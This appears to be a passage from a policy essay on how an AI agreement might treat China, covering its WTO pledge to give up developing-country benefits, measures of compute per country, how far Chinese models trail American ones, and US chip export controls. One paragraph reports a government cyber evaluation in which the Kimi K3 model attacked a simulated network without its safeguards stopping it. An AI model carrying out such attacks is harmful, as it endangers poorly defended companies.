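The exception for existing agreements is valuable because China has the world's largest farm output and may still subsidise it by up to 8.5% of its value, instead of the 5% that applies to developed countries.

The promise is firmer for future talks than for current ones. Members have negotiated over fisheries and agriculture for more than twenty years, and their drafts contain many provisions for developing countries. China could argue that some of these have already been agreed and still apply to it.

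Li Qiang's pledge not to "seek" special treatment leaves another gap. If a future agreement gave longer deadlines to all developing members, China would be entitled to them without asking. China has said it will not use the treatment requested by the G90, a large group of poorer members, which suggests it would turn down such deadlines too. Su Qingyi, a Chinese government economist quoted in CCPIT's *China won't seek special treatment in WTO pacts* (2025), took the announcement to mean that China would get the same treatment as developed countries. That reading fairly describes the intention but goes further than Li Qiang's words.

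### Separating a status from its benefits

A state can keep its category in a treaty while taking on the same duties as states outside that category. This arrangement suits both sides when they value different things. The United States mainly wanted China to follow the same rules as everyone else. China wanted to keep speaking for developing countries, which buy a growing share of its exports as American tariffs rise, and to protect its position in other treaties. Britain similarly argued in its own reform paper that the label matters less than who gets the benefits, and when. An AI treaty could also separate the label from the benefits.

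However, China's version is a political statement by one government, and a later government could reverse it. Britain has suggested making such opt-outs legally binding and recording them in a register, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé*, a survey of members' reform proposals (Naidu, 2026).

A country that gives up special treatment can still bargain for exceptions. The American reform paper accepts this, provided the exceptions are open to all members. A large economy with skilled negotiators may get much of what it wants that way.

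One country's decision also does not bind another. China's position paper says the pledge sets no precedent for China's treatment elsewhere, and Li Yihong called it a decision China had made for itself. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group of states welcomes voluntary opt-outs on the same understanding. This makes opt-outs easier to accept, but it also means somebody has to persuade each large economy separately.

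### How much the pledge cost China

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, called the announcement "a pivotal moment for the WTO". Washington had argued that no meaningful reform was possible until China and other large economies gave up these benefits, BusinessWorld reported, so on that view China had removed an obstacle to reform. China also lost a tactical advantage because it can no longer demand softer obligations for its farms and factories in new agreements, Lenk writes in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, a commentary for Sweden's National Board of Trade.

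Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, called the move "years too late" in Bloomberg's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025). She expected "little practical effect", because the WTO had no real negotiating agenda. Several negotiators in Geneva told Kanth much the same. A Chinese-side commentary in China-US Focus described the announcement as a move to adjust China's strategic position in the WTO, not a simple concession.

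The sceptics are right about the short term, since a promise about future agreements has no effect until one is reached. China's own defence, that it had seldom used special treatment, supports them because it implies that China gave up little by renouncing it. Lenk notes that experts disagree about whether special treatment has ever changed the outcome of a negotiation.

The pledge required little of China in 2025, but China could lose a great deal if members ever agree to new limits on farm or industrial subsidies. The pledge's effect on reform depended on whether Washington accepted it.

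### The American response

Okonjo-Iweala described Washington's first reaction as "positive — but also 'about time'", according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The official response two weeks later was colder. *U.S. criticizes China's forgoing of developing country benefits* (Monicken, 2025) reported that the United States told the WTO's General Council that China had given up the benefits only when there was "hardly anything left to lose", and that China's "abuse" of the status had helped to break the WTO's negotiations. American officials also found the pledge "very confusing", according to participants cited in *WTO* (Kanth, 2025).

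More than 50 countries spoke about the pledge at that meeting, but India did not. Several industrialised countries welcomed the pledge. Brazil and Jamaica said it reaffirmed every developing country's right to decide for itself whether to use special treatment.

Brazil and Jamaica's reading helps explain why Washington was not satisfied. China had given up benefits voluntarily, which left the principle of self-declaration intact and perhaps stronger. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office wrote that it was "unacceptable for significant players in the trading system to benefit from preferential treatment" (USTR 2025).

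In its March 2026 paper, the United States acknowledged that China's pledge seemed at first to answer the 2019 proposal, but objected that the part about current negotiations was conditional and did not cover certain provisions. The United States still wanted objective criteria for all WTO members, though not necessarily the four from 2019.

It also suggested extra criteria for negotiations in which the dominant producers are poorer countries, arguing that no member would accept obligations that the major producers escaped. This is a better argument than pointing to the size of China's economy because it depends on what each agreement covers, so a country could deserve easier terms on fishing but not on steel.

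### Yaoundé and the talks since

The WTO held its 14th ministerial conference (MC14) in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Two weeks earlier, the American ambassador, Joseph Barloon, had said he could not accept the draft reform plan, according to Reuters' *US rejects WTO reform proposal before Cameroon meeting* (2026).

In Yaoundé, the United States blamed self-declaration for the WTO's dysfunction. China replied that criteria imposed from outside would marginalise the most vulnerable members, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *The 14th WTO Ministerial Conference* (2026). China was defending other members' right to claim benefits through self-declaration, though it had just promised not to seek new ones itself.

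Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reported that the draft declaration on reform covered special treatment but left any substantive recommendations to the next conference. Ministers did not adopt the draft. *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026) reported that they did approve a decision on special treatment in the agreements on food safety and product standards, and that members had already settled this decision in Geneva.

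The conference failed mainly because members disagreed over how long to extend a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, not because of China's status. Goh blames the United States for tying everything else to that issue. In May, Barloon told members that 164 of them had supported a compromise and two had not (*WTO General Council Meeting*, 2026). He also rejected the reform programme as "flawed" and asked for a new process.

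China's pledge did not lead to reform, though it may have removed one excuse for delay. Opposition to objective criteria for developing-country status extended well beyond China. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported from participants' accounts that most members rejected any change to self-declaration at meetings in June and July 2026.

On 28 September, China restated its position, opposing the use of "objective criteria" to decide which members may have special treatment and proposing to assess members' particular needs instead, according to the Xinhua report from Geneva *中方世贸组织改革提案关于发展的建议获成员积极回应* (焦, 2026). Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the African Group agreed that simple numerical indicators could not measure such varied needs. Japan, the EU and Britain were willing to discuss needs assessments, which does not commit them to any position on who qualifies.

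Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that by late October the talks had produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement. When members returned to special treatment on 26 November, they discussed two narrow G90 proposals, on balance-of-payments rules and customs valuation, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Any new test for developing-country status would need consensus, so China can keep the label at the WTO as long as it, or almost any other developing member, objects to such a test.

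## Measuring China's standing in AI, in total and per person

If negotiators wanted an objective test for AI, of the kind the United States has asked for at the WTO, they would have to choose between total and per-person measures. A total measure might count all the AI computing power on a country's territory, while a per-person measure would divide that total by the population. The choice greatly affects how advanced China looks, because it has about four times as many people as the United States.

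Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit does not account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a data centre can train a model.

### What dividing by population does

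In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI had records of about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, according to *US vs China*, a website that restates its data. The table divides these totals by rounded populations to give per-person figures. It also includes three other countries, each with one hypothetical data centre of 81,000 H100-equivalents, to show the effect of population alone. The 81,000 figure is the estimated size of a data centre that Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia.

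| Country | H100-equivalents | People (millions) | Per million people | Rank in total | Rank per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 342 | 2,500 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 110,000 | 1,405 | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| India, with one such site | 81,000 | 1,460 | 55 | Joint 3 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates, with one such site | 81,000 | 11 | 7,400 | Joint 3 | 1 |
| Malawi, with one such site | 81,000 | 22 | 3,700 | Joint 3 | 2 |

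The United States has about eight times as much AI computing power as China in total, and about 32 times as much per person. Per-person figures depend heavily on population, so the same data center would raise the average in the United Arab Emirates by more than 130 times as much as in India. A large enough data center would put Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world, ahead of the United States per person, even if only a foreign company used its chips.

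The American and Chinese figures are rough, covering only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters by performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public data on over 500 systems, put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of five to one rather than eight to one. Both sets of figures are also more than a year and a half old, a long time in this industry.

### How much compute China has

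In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the computers in the site's four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated the power draw from how much heat those units could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the three buildings already running.

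Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

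The site is growing, but slowly by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and American companies have run every site that held the record.

One site is a poor guide to a whole country, though. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, those chips alone equal about 690,000 H100s, six times the Chinese total in the table. The United States has added much more in the same period. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

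Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese developers may use more compute abroad than all the 910C chips at home provide. Counting chips by location attributes this capacity to the host country. Counting by owner can also miss who uses the chips. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of an earlier site, Colossus 1, and Anthropic as its user.

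The forecast may already be out of date. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' outputs for training. Smuggled chips are hard to count, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

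An agreement that measured countries by total compute would therefore need two declarations, one from the country where the chips are and one from the country whose developers use them. Without the second, the agreement could undercount China's compute, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Compute matters to an agreement mainly because of the models it produces, and Chinese models are much closer to American ones in capability than the compute figures suggest. Researchers measure this gap in months, counting back to when the best American models first matched a Chinese model's current score.

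Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months. American models were still at the top of the index in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Estimates for 2026 of how far Chinese models trail the US frontier range from a few weeks to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

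Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that only two very recent American models beat it in one independent ranking, and quoted an American think-tank fellow who concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) came close to the same conclusion, citing a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in which Kimi K3 beat both models.

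Government testers looked at something more relevant to a safety agreement. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments:

- The testers gave each model 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.
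- They also set the models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

A model can evidently rank near the top at building websites and well behind at hacking. Kimi K3 still finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to well-defended ones.

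By autumn the best Chinese model on such tasks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while developers of closed models do not release the weights.

Chinese sources give smaller gaps. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. The article also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a 3% difference in performance in the autumn, down from 9% in May, and Stanford's AI Index, which found 2.7% in March. The Stanford figure for March is lower than the Bloomberg figure for May because the two used different measures. A 3% gap could still take months to close if each new generation of models improves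 scores by only a few points.

The kind of test affects the result too. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The comparison includes models from outside China, but it probably applies to Chinese models because the leading Chinese developers release many of theirs openly.

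The newest estimate is one of the largest. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that the gap could reach nine months, and Parekh gave the same number, up from three to six months. The nine-month figure is a prediction about the effect of new American restrictions, not a test result. On the evidence so far, half a year is a reasonable estimate for dangerous capabilities, and the gap is probably smaller for everyday work.

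### Why compute and capability come apart

In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 145 on the index. The American model Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as much, and scored 147. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute between two models that scored two points apart.

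*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts said the gap had also narrowed because Chinese developers had become more efficient.

The dispute matters for a treaty that would slow development. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including copied model outputs. They argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would slow down too if much of their progress comes from copying, because they would have fewer new models to copy, but they would keep going if it comes from efficiency.

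Efficient training also makes compute a less reliable trigger for duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking used less than half that. A treaty with the same threshold and no test of capability would not have covered Kimi K2 Thinking, one of China's best models of 2025.

### Money, research and use

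Investment gives a similar picture to compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026), though investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. Spending comparisons are imperfect because a dollar buys different amounts in the two countries and company spending leaves out state support such as cheap electricity.

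Counting developers makes China look stronger. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. That breadth would raise China's total in a count of notable models, but such a count would give the same weight to a frontier model and a model six months behind.

Chinese experts are more critical of the country's research than the headline gap would suggest. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, told China Daily that China lagged in original innovation, harder reasoning and the use of software tools. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wanted China to produce more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements on other people's ideas. Money is not the main obstacle, at least nationally. China spends a larger share of its economy on research and development than many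 European countries do, according to the Our World in Data text on HumanProgress.

The share of people who use AI is the most natural per-person measure, but commercial statistics often record something else. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, with about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 30 days. That figure reflects developers' demand for a Chinese model, and many of those developers may live outside China. The security company Recorded Future (2025) could not determine whether AI use had spread further in the United States or in China. It found China ahead in many industries on one indicator, patents, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention.

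Even a good survey of users would count someone who asks a chatbot for recipes once a month the same as a hospital that reads every scan with AI. Output per hour worked would reflect more of the economic benefit, though it depends on many things besides AI. China's output per hour is still far below that of high-income countries.

### Equal entitlement to a hazard

The total is the right measure for the danger from a single model. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous whether its developer comes from a country of 1.4 billion people or 11 million. Chinese experts have accepted the premise of this argument. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) wrote that AI's risks cross borders and that no nation can remain unaffected.

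The best argument for counting per person comes from the climate debate. The atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, and there is no good reason to let an American emit more than an Indian. On this view, each country's fair allowance is proportional to its population, and comparing national totals would penalize China for having many people.

The per-person argument works well for carbon because nearly everyone causes emissions, for example by heating a home or travelling, and because the damage depends on the total. One person can emit a little less so that another can emit a little more. Frontier training is different because only a handful of companies do it, without the involvement of a country's other residents, and because a frontier model can't be divided into small, harmless shares.

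The United States has three frontier developers for 342 million people, or one for every 114 million. If every country were entitled to the same number per person, China would get 12, India 13 and the world about 72, while the United Arab Emirates would get a tenth of one. Each additional developer would be another chance for a serious accident or theft. People in China, like everyone else, would be exposed to the risk from all 72, so the entitlement would be worth little to the people who held it.

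The argument for equal entitlement is stronger if an agreement limits compute itself. A freeze at the levels in the table would leave the United States with eight times China's compute, and 32 times as much per person, for as long as it lasted. China could fairly object that this rewards whoever built first. Much of the compute would run models for doctors, schools and businesses, and people can share it much as they share electricity.

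Population is a sensible basis for dividing the compute that serves users, but a poor reason to excuse any developer from testing. However, a larger Chinese allowance for services would be safe only if inspectors could confirm that nobody was using it for a secret training run.

### Small rich states

The United Arab Emirates is the hard case for both measures because it has few people and a lot of money, and is building very large data centres with American partners.

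To match the American figure of 2,500 per million people, they would need only about 27,500 H100-equivalents, a third of what Horinger has. A cluster of that size, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, could perform about 8.5 × 10^25 operations. That is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for training GPT-5, so a country with such a cluster should have to report large training runs.

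A per-person threshold at the American level would impose that duty on the Emirates, but China could build up to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about three times the capacity of Colossus 2, before the duty applied to it. The ozone treaty's 0.3 kg per-person test similarly left China ample room to grow. A national threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the opposite flaw, covering China but not the Emirates.

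A threshold for each training run, backed by a test of what the finished model can do, would treat the two countries alike. It would also make responsibility easier to assign when an American or Chinese company trains a model in Abu Dhabi. The host government could report the chips and admit inspectors, while the developer's home government made sure the model passed its tests.

Help with access to AI should depend on a measure other than compute, such as income or the share of people who can afford to use AI. The Emirates would then not qualify even if they had very little compute, while Malawi would qualify even if a foreign company had a data centre there. China would have some claim because of its poorer regions, but its average income is close to the World Bank's high-income line, so it would have much lower priority than Malawi.

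## US chip export controls as a ranking of countries

The United States already ranks countries for access to AI chips, mainly by how far it trusts their governments and without regard to their income or population. It puts China in the lowest group because China is under a US arms embargo. The ozone, climate and trade treaties give easier terms to poorer countries, but under the chip rules a very poor country can get the worst terms.

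### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both their own speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the modified versions. BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip.

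The 2023 rules also reached beyond China. Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials feared Chinese institutions were renting chips in other countries, or building data centres there through shell companies. BIS therefore required licences for exports to several more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, using lists it already kept for other purposes, such as controlling missile technology.

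A buyer could improve its position by replacing Chinese partners with American ones. G42, an Emirati AI company, got Nvidia chips after months of talks in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner.

### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

Bargaining with one country at a time was slow, so in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a system of chip export controls for the whole world. The table combines the text of the rule, from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), with country counts from Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) and the names of some middle-tier countries from Bean's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*.

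| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025–27, or up to twice that after an agreement with Washington |
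| Bottom | About two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Macau | BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence |

The legal cap for each country in the middle tier was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. India had the same cap as Malta, despite having about 2,500 times the population.

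There were three ways around the cap:

- Small orders did not count. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the limit at about 1,700 H100-equivalents, and the rule applied it to each buyer every year.
- A company based in the top tier, such as Microsoft, could get a general approval to build abroad if it met security standards. It could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.
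- A company based in the middle tier, such as G42, could apply for approval in a single country. It had to accept security checks and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights.

The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, though no model at the time was large enough to qualify. It in effect sorted countries into only two ranks for weights, because BIS would by default refuse a license to any company based outside the top tier, whether Polish or Chinese.

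The restrictions on bottom-tier countries also applied to facilities abroad whose parent companies were based in those countries. A data centre in Germany with a Chinese parent company faced the same presumption of refusal as one in Beijing.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and Brookings predicted that it would push the middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China had no chips to spare, since Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre abroad with its advanced AI chips. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. At the same time, it issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips. The caps on the middle tier therefore never took effect, but the US continued to refuse nearly all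 exports of controlled chips to China, as it had before the rule.

### Sorting by trust instead of need

The bottom tier is the US arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5. The United States stopped selling weapons to China after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, so the embargo predates frontier AI models by decades.

Alliances alone explain the top tier less well. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, were in the middle tier, while Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the top one. Winter-Levy notes that some top-tier countries play key roles in making AI hardware, as Taiwan and the Netherlands do. Officials seem to have considered whether a government would keep American technology from reaching China, and whether the United States needed that government's help.

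BIS did not sort countries by need. In January 2025 the embargo list also included Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, which are among the poorest countries in the world. Washington had embargoed them because of civil wars. This put South Sudan in the same tier as China, while Malawi, which is also very poor, was in the same tier as Switzerland. A university in Malawi could have bought a few hundred chips under the exception for small orders, but one in South Sudan could not have used the exception.

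South Sudan lost very little in practice, because nobody was planning a large data centre there. But its case shows that being in the bottom tier is no evidence that a country can build frontier AI, so negotiators could not use the American list to decide which countries have frontier obligations under an AI treaty.

China can block its own reclassification under the ozone and climate treaties, but it has no say over its place on the embargo list. Growing richer or poorer would not change its place either.

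BIS did consider a scheme much closer to a compute threshold. Fudan University describes a draft, leaked in March 2026 and then withdrawn, that would have sorted purchases by size. The lightest tier reportedly covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

### What the United States let China buy

American policy towards China changed direction several times after the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just within the limits for China. The Trump administration halted sales of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

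Later that year Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. A January 2026 rule required BIS to consider each sale separately and limited sales to chips with a processing performance below 21,000 units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

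CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the rule (CNAS 2026). Those chips would have more computing power than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, and would amount to 17 times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for India or Poland. For some months, then, a country in the bottom group could in principle buy far more than a country in the middle tier would have been allowed.

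China bought far fewer. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reluctance among senior American officials doesn't seem to have been the cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

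The Chinese government was the other obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. According to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

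Nvidia stopped selling licensed chips to China in November. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter but was leaving them out of its forecasts.

### Smuggling, rented chips and Huawei

Chinese developers have also used American Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, even though the United States does not let China buy them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. An export lawyer it quotes suggests that some of this training may have happened in data centres outside China.

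Investigators have concentrated on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went on to Malaysia. Nobody has yet proved in court that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

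On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he declines to appear on 17 December.

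Two weeks before the hearing, BIS had tightened the rules on renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100-equivalents. Linked data centres count as one.
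- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Suppliers need licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Sales to qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.
- BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which it had left on the books without enforcing for eighteen months.

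The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed tracking the chips and letting Congress review export licences for China.

Huawei produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, so it can replace only part of what China loses. Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad that the new rule could matter more than the end of H200 sales. However, each restriction makes Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei, which the Chinese government was already steering them to do.

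### The security case and the charge of discrimination

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies chip controls by citing intelligence assessments that powerful AI models could support advanced military uses and cyberattacks, help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. Chips are practical to control because developers need many of them and few companies can make them. Once a chip is in China, American officials can't tell whether a hospital or the army is using it.

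This is a good reason to keep chips from a military rival, but it does not explain everything Washington has done. If H200s in China were a serious danger, a 25% tariff would not reduce it. The same document also cites a law that ties national security to keeping America's technological leadership, so officials have an economic motive as well as a military one. Huang defends the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that American industry would harm the US by giving up the Chinese market, but his company also has an interest in selling there.

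China objects to the controls in principle. In June 2026 its commerce ministry asked the United States to end "discriminatory measures" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In November its foreign ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of US law to other countries' business (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry added that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures.

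The charge of discrimination accurately describes the rules, which single out companies by where they or their parents are based, even if the company is a hospital supplier with no link to the army. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction also has substance. A Malaysian company now needs its supplier to get a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can receive without one.

The discrimination may be justified. A government may reasonably refuse to arm a rival, and if chips have military uses, that requires discriminating by country. China has done the same, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States before later suspending the ban. China's stronger complaint is that the controls have no clear limit, since Washington has never said what China could do, short of ceasing to be a rival, to have them lifted.

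### Rival or victim?

People could draw opposite conclusions from the controls about what China would owe under an AI agreement.

*The controls show that China is a frontier power.* Since 2022 the United States has designed its chip export rules mainly to keep frontier computing power from China. It would be unlikely to do this if China were an ordinary developing country. On this view, China cannot ask for lighter duties on the grounds of weakness when its main rival considers it strong enough to need containing.

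The ranking is good evidence of what the United States believes about China, but it adds little evidence about China itself. South Sudan faces the same presumption of refusal, so a country's place in the ranking does not by itself show that it is a frontier power. Better evidence is that Chinese companies train models about half a year behind the best American ones, which would be just as relevant without export controls. China could also fairly object to letting an opponent's threat assessment determine its treaty obligations.

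*The controls deny China the means to catch up, so it is owed relief.* The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities ties a country's duties to its capacity, and the United States, another party to the agreement, has deliberately reduced China's capacity. The United States would be restricting China's access to chips while asking it to carry the same burdens.

The controls have reduced China's computing capacity by an uncertain amount. Chinese companies also spend less, they have used American chips abroad, and their government turned away most of the H200s it was offered. A larger problem is that the controls don't make the duties in an AI treaty harder to meet. If anything, they make them lighter, because a company with fewer chips has fewer training runs to report and fewer models to test. The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries for the cost of complying with the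 ozone treaty, but lost chip purchases are not a cost of complying with an AI treaty.

China's claim to relief is much stronger if the agreement limits compute, because a freeze would preserve an American lead that the export controls helped to create. The two conclusions are therefore partly compatible, because China could owe the same safety duties as the United States and still deserve a larger share of computing power than it has now.

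### Relaxed controls as payment

China joined the Montreal Protocol to get money and to escape trade restrictions. In an AI agreement, easier access to chips could serve as both incentives. China would accept reporting, testing and inspection, and in return the United States would approve more chip sales or rentals. Neither government appears to have proposed this in public.

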